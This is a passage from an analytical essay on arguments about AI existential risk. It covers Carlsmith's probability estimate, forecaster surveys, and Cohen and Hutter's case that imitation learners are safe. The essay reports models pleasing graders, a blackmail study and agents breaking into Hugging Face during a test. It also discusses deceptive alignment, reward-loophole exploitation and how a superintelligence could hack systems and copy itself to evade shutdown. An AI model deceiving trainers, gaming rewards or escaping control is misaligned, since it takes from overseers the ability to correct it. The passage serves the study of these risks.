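The longest-running dispute is about human values. Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI's writers had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a good grasp of what people value, and that GPT-4 had shown otherwise. Their defenders replied that understanding was never supposed to be the hard part. They had some support in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay in which MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could understand what its makers wanted and still not be motivated to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore did not invent their position after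 the fact, but they did not predict that models would usually act on their understanding. They answer that the models are only doing what training rewarded, which again raises the problem of what good behaviour can show.

One forum commenter defended the book's case by saying that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers that current models can't carry out, it is reasonable to worry that a later model might use it. This is a sound reason not to demand that everything be demonstrated in advance. But the case also depends on the premise that training gives systems aims their developers did not intend, and people can investigate that premise now.

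Nobody can run an experiment on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test whether training leaves unintended aims behind, whether more training makes them stronger, and whether removing them in one setting removes them in others. OpenAI and Apollo Research's study of o3 is one such test, and its result favours the book, because the model became more inclined to please its grader over the course of training. The theory would lose support if researchers found fewer unintended aims in each successive heavily trained model, using methods that did not depend on the models' own reports. Yudkowsky and Soares would strengthen their case by stating how many such results they would accept as evidence against it.

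### One attempt or many

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people will be able to see what goes wrong and correct it. If people genetically engineered their descendants to be more intelligent over many generations, the last generation could easily defeat unenhanced people, but there would have been plenty of time to notice problems. Barnett and colleagues say AI has already improved in this way, with OpenAI's models becoming far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them.

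In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons and say that how fast the dragons grow up makes little difference, because the adults will roast their captors either way. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer, and they are right that the story is not evidence.

But gradual progress does not remove the problem, because there will still be a first system that could win if it tried. The dispute is about whether what developers learn from systems just below that level will also apply just above it. Fixing problems as they arise requires that weaker systems show the same faults, that people notice them, and that the damage is small enough to survive. Weaker systems may not show the same faults because, as Cohen argued, a system too weak to win has a reason to behave well. The improvement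 from GPT-1 to GPT-5 does not test this, since none of those models had any prospect of winning.

Some of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI capability might grow. A forum commenter points out that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a very long time before *Homo sapiens* quickly came to dominate the planet. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains this jump by a peculiarity of evolution. Nearly everything an animal learned died with it, until people could pass on substantial amounts of knowledge and each generation could build on the last. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, so they don't lose learning on this scale and can't get a similar jump by fixing the loss. This is a good reason not to expect the same jump in AI, but it doesn't rule out a jump with another cause, such as AI systems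 speeding up AI research.

Other critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but think people will have several chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this view as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, people can decide not to build a superintelligence, not to let it control the resources it depends on, not to automate the whole economy, and not to give it access to weapons. If all else fails, they can turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think every checkpoint after the system exists is unreliable. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, hack into facilities that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off.

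This answer shares the weakness that Barnett and colleagues complain about, because it derives its conclusion from the definition of superintelligence and not from observation. It does show that "we would just turn it off" is no better supported. Swoboda and colleagues put more hope in the decision not to build the system. But developers would have to recognise in time that they were about to build something dangerous, which is hard because new abilities have often appeared unexpectedly, and competitors would have to agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues noted in January 2025 that no leading laboratory had joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, where one of them works. That is less discouraging now that both Amodei and Altman have talked about managing the pace of development.

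### The charge in academic journals and papers

Academics have made similar accusations, using different standards of evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and much loose talk of machines becoming conscious. In their view, such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. This may well be a fair description of those papers, but the review left out work that was not peer-reviewed, and much of the technical research on misalignment appears outside journals. Because they ran their search in September 2024, their sample also could not include any of the 2025 experiments.

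*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the steps of the classic argument one by one and reports that nobody has observed any of them. It starts with the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. El Louadi says that no AI system has ever shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement, and that sixty years without it should make people more sceptical. But for most of those years no machine could write a useful program, so the absence of self-improvement was not informative.

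El Louadi also argues that progress is becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because gains on any such test must shrink as scores approach 100%.

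His three "not observed" claims have aged differently:

| What El Louadi said nobody had observed by November 2025 | How the claim stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement without people | It still holds for a process without people. But Amodei now cites AI's growing ability to speed up its own development as a reason to slow down. |
| Autonomous strategic awareness | It was already doubtful after the blackmail study, in which models worked out how to use a secret as leverage, and is harder to defend since the July 2026 break-in. |
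| Lethal misalignment that people cannot correct | It still holds, but if the worst version happened, there would be nobody left to report it. |

El Louadi also claims that the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but gives no measurements to support this. His main concern is that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

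Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, shares this worry about distraction. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, he calls AGI an illusion. He argues that the concept is incoherent, that people mistakenly credit machines with motives of their own, and that they wrongly assume superior intelligence would bring almost unlimited power. His point about motives does not apply to versions of the argument that define a goal by what a system does, as Koch and colleagues did for their game agents. His point about power is stronger, because intelligence does not by itself produce factories or armies, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a story to explain how an AI would acquire them.

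Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument before El Louadi and Mueller published their versions, and found little evidence for it. Investment in AI rose as people began to talk about extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Politicians also still paid attention to present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill that dealt with catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data, for example, might do nothing about a superintelligence. But the distraction argument is only about where attention should go, so a critic who uses it still has to show separately that the risk is small.

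*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most developed alternative to the book's picture. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might settle it. This criticism is milder than calling the theory unfalsifiable, and more defensible, because it allows for tests like the one researchers ran on o3.

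Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the paperclip maximiser argument. They argue that companies will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it a large one. This gradual process would have caught the boat that circled its lagoon. It would be less likely to catch a model that behaves well when it recognises a test, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on. Their answer also assumes that an AI has only the power people choose to give it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them, and they did it during a test, when developers are supposed to find out whether they can trust a system.

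## Six premises multiplied: estimating the probability of catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them.

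The premises concern systems that are better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and they need not be superintelligent. He gave these probabilities for 2070:

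1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in this way and do enormous harm, say over $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
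6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 80% for incentives, for example, applies to a world where people can build APS systems. The chance that all six premises hold is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six original numbers in the report.

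Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about alignment because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems beforehand. The next premise relies on instrumental convergence, but it also requires people to have responded badly to earlier warnings. Disempowerment goes further still, since an AI could cause $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and be very far from controlling the world. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, though he isn't confident that these would be enough.

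The total depends heavily on the two premises Carlsmith put at 40%. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might raise both to 80%, which gives about 21%. Someone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues that developers will fix problems as they arise might lower both to 10%, which gives about 0.3%. Their totals would differ by a factor of 64 even though they agree on the other four premises. A tenfold reduction, which some philosophers claim for agents built on language models, would lower Carlsmith's 5% to 0.5%. Anyone who thinks the agents of 2026 already count as APS systems can raise that premise from 65% to 100%, which gives about 8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

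### Too many steps, or too little behind each one

One objection to this method is that a long enough chain of premises makes any conclusion look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the answer depends on how many premises there are. Someone who puts 80% on every premise gets 33% from five of them and 11% from ten, even though dividing an argument more finely doesn't make its conclusion less likely. Each estimate should also assume that the earlier premises have come true, which is hard to imagine properly. The estimate for disempowerment, for instance, should come from picturing a world where misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion in damage. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example because somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

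Carlsmith accepts that the last point makes his product a lower bound. To check for the other problems, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. His better reply is that guessing the conclusion directly can hide how many separate things have to happen. A takeover does require several of them, so multiplying still makes sense, but the complaint is a reason to compare the product with estimates reached in other ways.

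The opposite complaint is that the numbers are only feelings, and multiplying them makes them look like measurements. Carlsmith comes close to agreeing, writing that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, Bates tried to deal with this by giving each premise a range of possible probabilities. The essay estimates the risk at about 1.6% and concludes that it is more likely than not to be below 3%. To see how ranges can have this effect, suppose there are two premises, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. The average for each is 40%, so multiplying the averages gives 16%. But the four possible combinations give 1%, 7%, 7% and 49%, so the risk is well below 16% in three of the four cases. Someone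 who has to act without knowing which case is true should still use the 16% average, because it gives full weight to the 49% case, so ranges alone are no reason to worry less.

### What groups of forecasters have said

Groups of forecasters also disagree about the risk, even though asking many people should at least even out individual moods. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts debated extinction with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). The experts also disagreed widely among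 themselves, with a quarter at 0.25% or below and another quarter at 12% or above. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

The latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, asked about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and kept 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was 10%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

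The median had doubled since the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but the mean had risen much less, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The doubling therefore probably exaggerates how much researchers' views changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute's expert panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 5% and 10%. The survey closed a month before the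 Hugging Face break-in, so these estimates don't reflect it.

| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
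| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute panel, May and June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

The questions differ too much for these figures to form a trend. Only the AI Impacts survey would count permanent disempowerment without mass death. An AI-related disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors in control would count only under the 2026 panel's question.

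Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined less strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded that, at about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figure.

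Non-response is also a problem for the AI Impacts figures. About half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. If only a fifth of non-respondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, and the median would fall below 10%. Nobody knows whether the missing answers would have been lower. Worried people may be more likely to reply, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

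Estimates can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before the event began. These people had chosen to attend, though their question also differed slightly from the one AI Impacts used.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates, so their agreement with the researchers' median is not independent confirmation.

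### The public estimates of autumn 2026

The estimates that newspapers reported in September came from individuals. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Paul Christiano gave estimates, which he says are subjective, of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three (Inc. Russia, 2026). These imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to grow.

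Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

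As people repeat such numbers, they can easily lose track of who gave them and what they measure. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits the 10% to Jacob Coxon, while other reports credit Hubinger. Hubinger was talking about everybody dying and Christiano about people losing control, though their figures look close.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects that nobody can hold these forecasters to account. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, tested vague expert predictions by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method does not work for a prediction that everyone will die. Harford also suspects that people make such predictions partly to get attention, and that these predictions distract from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

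Tetlock now takes part in a project where AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, down to those that kill a thousand people. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. These systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. This contradicts Hubinger's estimate, since a disaster that killed everyone by 2036 would also have killed a billion people by 2050. Different wording can't explain the gap, so at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

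### Whether governments can use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic with data on similar past events, a sound theory or a good track record, and that none of these exists for extinction from AI.

We lack the data to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably, and there is no accepted theory of how technology and governments will develop that could replace it. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but these are little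 help in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

To show why a track record doesn't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better score.

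That number is so large partly because their forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough to show the difference. So we can test how well people estimate rare events. But nobody has a thousand questions about events that resemble the end of the world, and somebody who is good at predicting factory explosions may know nothing about superintelligence.

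They also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a stranger's hunch doesn't meet that standard. When they reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote in a preface that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

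The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express a bet about the future even when they make no forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 unit and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth having if the risk exceeds 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as not worth the cost is acting as if the risk were lower. A comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting from the level of risk at which a decision would change.

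The disagreement among forecasters therefore matters less for some policies than for others. The medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, would both justify a rule with a threshold of 0.2%. If the rule cost 10 units, the threshold would be 2%, and the government would have to decide which group to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander replied in the AI Snake Oil discussion of the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to prove the case. This is a reasonable political principle for deciding who should lose when the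 evidence is poor, but it does not show that the risk is small. Many researchers would decide differently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Another reader of the essay raised a problem for both sides, which is that a single probability of doom doesn't specify what precautions it already assumes. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, but there is no obvious "no precautions" case to compare with, because developers try to make their products controllable anyway. Carlsmith's separate premises are more useful here than his overall estimate, because a government can ask which of them a policy would affect. For example, if better testing halved the chance that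 dangerous systems look attractive to use, it would halve the overall estimate, whatever the other five numbers were.

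## A model that only imitates people

Carlsmith gave his premise about alignment a single probability that covered every training method, but the method may matter a great deal. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, even if it became very advanced. They do worry about other kinds of AI, and had argued three years earlier that an advanced RL agent would try to seize control of its own reward.

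The exception is the imitation learner, which only copies people. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.

One objection to worries about AI takeover is that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to work out what we want. Cohen and Hutter think this is a bad objection in the case of reinforcement learning, because an RL agent could know exactly what people want and still choose whatever earns more reward. The objection works much better for an imitation learner, whose whole task is to work out what a person would do. As it gets better at this task, it should become less likely to try to take over the world.

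### Six counterarguments

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitation learner would be dangerous anyway. Most of them describe some part of the system that takes over its behaviour and uses it for other ends. The attention-director and deceptive-alignment arguments need a fuller discussion, but the other four are quick to state:

- **Cartesian demon.** Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe its data was the work of intelligent beings in another universe. They would reproduce human behaviour faithfully, then slip in a few well-timed "mistakes" to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would first have to pick out our world from many others, so it is simpler for the predictor to suppose that the data came straight from such a world.
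- **Simplicity of optimality.** David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a predictor might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the data ever took over the world to make sure of achieving X, so the simpler rule fits badly.
- **Character destiny.** In a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe that it is the AI in a story about an AI takeover, and plays the part. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of their stories would not contain a plan that works.
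- **Rational subroutine.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate people's planning must contain a planner, which Cohen and Hutter take to imply that the planner would discover the advantages of taking control. They reply that people plan rather lazily, and that a planner inside a simulation only produces a plan. Something else would have to carry it out.

The reply to Branwen looks the weakest of these. It depends on human authors' ignorance, but an AI playing a villain could do serious damage with methods that many people know.

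### The part that decides what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky criticised the idea that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals. His example was a person who says "7:30" when a friend asks the time. That person implicitly wanted to answer, even though they don't seem to be pursuing anything, and they had to look at a watch bought for the purpose.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. A system that predicts what people will do sometimes has to choose what to analyse. For example, to predict the next line of a chess commentary, it might have to choose between the position and the commentator's habits. They argue that the part of the system that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately. By instrumental convergence, they conclude, that part will try to take control of humanity and its resources, since more computers would help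 it predict.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the next prediction is a very short-term goal, so world conquest would be an odd way to pursue it. Their main reply is that this part of the system would have no good reason to believe its choices affect the outside world. An agent needs a model of what its actions do in order to plan, and two models would fit everything that has happened so far. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, and nothing after that matters. In Model M, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth and could affect the world through it. The agent would have a reason to think about taking over only if it believed Model M. But its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the prediction came out, so Model M adds a complication that isn't needed to explain anything observed. By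 Occam's razor, the agent should ignore Model M.

A critic might say that Model M requires nothing extra, because a system that predicts people well must already contain a lot of information about Earth, including its computers, one of which is running the system. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner must predict what would happen if it took actions that it does not take. Even a complete description of Earth includes only the actions the planner does take. To compare its options, the planner would need an additional rule that connects each possible choice to the state of a particular machine.

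This comparison resembles the one between the magic box and the camera, but the advantage is reversed. An RL agent has seen its actions affect physical things, whereas the attention director never has. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore seems right for a system that only learns to predict. The reply no longer holds once developers train a model on the results of its own actions, because those results are evidence that its choices affect the world.

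### The part that waits

The deceptive-alignment argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this argument, gradient descent produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner understands that it is in training, and that whenever the network fails to predict what the person did, the training program will change the network's parameters, which may also change the planner's goal. It therefore has a reason to imitate people perfectly until training ends, then pursue its real goal once developers put the network to use. Nobody could distinguish this network from one that only imitates people by their behaviour in training, because the planner behaves well on purpose.

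Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen, and their examples involved RL agents. Cohen and Hutter complain that many people have since applied the argument to every kind of machine learning, and they give two reasons why it fails for imitation.

First, the planner would need two very specific beliefs: that the world continues after the next update to the network, and that the updated network is still "it", with interests worth protecting. Neither belief helps to predict what a person will do next, and training favours a planner only for its help with prediction. A planner that thinks of its world as ending with the current computation would help just as much.

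The second reason is that the planner could not protect itself. To pass as an honest imitator, the network has to contain some part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves this part's answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter point out requires no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something that always approves, or to reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. The planner can't steer the updates, because approving the answer is the only choice that keeps it hidden. If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to decay from disuse. They compare it to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gets worse at music when its developers train it only on pictures.

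They concede that this second reason is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network. They also don't measure how quickly gradient descent removes unused parts of the network, and a planner that lasted through most of training might last to the end. The first reason is stronger, but only for pure imitation. Developers tell a modern assistant that it is an AI system, and reinforcement learning makes beliefs about how they train it useful to it, as OpenAI and Apollo Research's study of o3 suggests.

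### Would people turn down the power?

Grilo (2024) shared an early version of the paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* in a forum post with the same title. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raised the most important objection in the comments. He pointed out that nobody has taken total control of humanity because nobody has been able to. We have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could, so we can't infer from history that an imitation of a person would decline to take control.

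Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power at some point. He argued that someone with $10 million would rather invest it safely than take great risks to reach $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett agreed that people would avoid such risks, but not that they would stop wanting more. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the consent of others, provided they could get it and spend it.

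Barnett is right that the absence of world dictators is weak evidence about human motives. Cohen and Hutter's other premise, that very few people would accept extinction, is stronger. As Grilo observed, people often want power because they want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it. But a system that imitated an ambitious person might rule the world permanently without killing anyone. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction, so it gives us much less reason to think this outcome is unlikely.

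Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people want extinction or mass death, including certain radical environmentalists and religious extremists. Grilo answered that such groups could not afford to train the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate most people, who don't want this. This answer addresses the risk of a terrorist group training its own model, but it is less reassuring about a model trained on the internet, which has to predict extremists' writing along with everyone else's and may imitate them if the preceding text sounds like them.

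Barnett nevertheless agreed with the paper's title. He expects imitation learners to be safe because he doubts that imitation would give them godlike powers, but he adds that their weakness is a poor safeguard in the long run.

### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting what someone will write may take more intelligence than writing it. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

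Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads "8633" has to work out the factors to predict what comes next. This is easy with small numbers, but no known method could do it in a reasonable time for primes hundreds of digits long, although a computer could still multiply them in an instant. Less artificial text raises the same difficulty. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to know how the experiment came out, whereas the scientists only had to run it and write down what happened. People also spend hours polishing text that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

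Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict that person's mistakes. She makes the same mistakes when she plays the part, but this does not mean she is as prone to error as that person.

This argument refutes the idea that human data sets a strict ceiling, since a model can always lower its loss by predicting better than a person could. It does not show that training will produce a model that predicts that well. Lists of large numbers with their prime factors make up a tiny part of the internet, so never learning to factor large numbers barely raises a model's loss. Whether imitation could in practice lead to superintelligence is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky also infers that it would be surprising if these models thought as people do. One reader objected that he shows only that the training task is prediction, while his title makes a claim about what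 the trained models are.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, Cohen and Hutter can reply that their claim is about what the system does, and that an accurate predictor of people produces human-like behaviour however alien or brilliant the calculation behind it. But if developers then train a very good predictor of people to pursue a goal, it may apply abilities that no person has to that goal, without the guarantee that it will behave like a person.

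### The usual compromise

This is roughly what developers do. The same reader thought that the question of what a pure text predictor could do was already academic by 2024, because developers had added so many other kinds of training. In post-training, developers often combine the reward with a penalty for departing from the original imitator, so that the new model learns to maximise

E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

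where y is an answer, R(y) is its reward, π₀ is the imitator and π is the new model. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the imitator's. It is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers the new model gives, and it becomes very large if the model often gives answers that the imitator would almost never give. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

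The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

The new model multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model can give an honest answer that earns 0.5, or exploit a loophole in the grading that earns 1. The imitator uses the loophole once in 1,000 times. With a strong penalty, β = 0.5, the new model uses it about 0.3% of the time. This rises to about 13% with β = 0.1 and 96% with β = 0.05. The result also depends on how often the imitator used the loophole. If it did so only once in a billion times, the new model with β = 0.1 would use it about once in 7 million. If the imitator never used it, the new model would never use it, however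 large the reward, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The penalty therefore seems to keep the safety of imitation while adding some of the benefits of reinforcement learning. If people would never do something terrible, and the imitator copies them faithfully, the new model should never do it either.

### Why the penalty can fail

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) argues that this reasoning breaks down because the imitator only approximates people. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator can't be sure of this and gives a press a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new model that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, yet it sometimes presses the button, so its departure from the real person is infinite.

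A careful imitator has to leave such possibilities open, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express. It favours simple hypotheses at first, halving the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program's length. It then adjusts the weights to fit the data.

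One hypothesis is that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until 1 January 2030, and from then on will do whatever earns the most reward. No data from before 2030 can distinguish the two, because they predict the same behaviour up to that date. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, but perhaps not much longer, since "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. If it took only 20 extra bits, the ideal imitator would give it about a millionth of the weight of the first.

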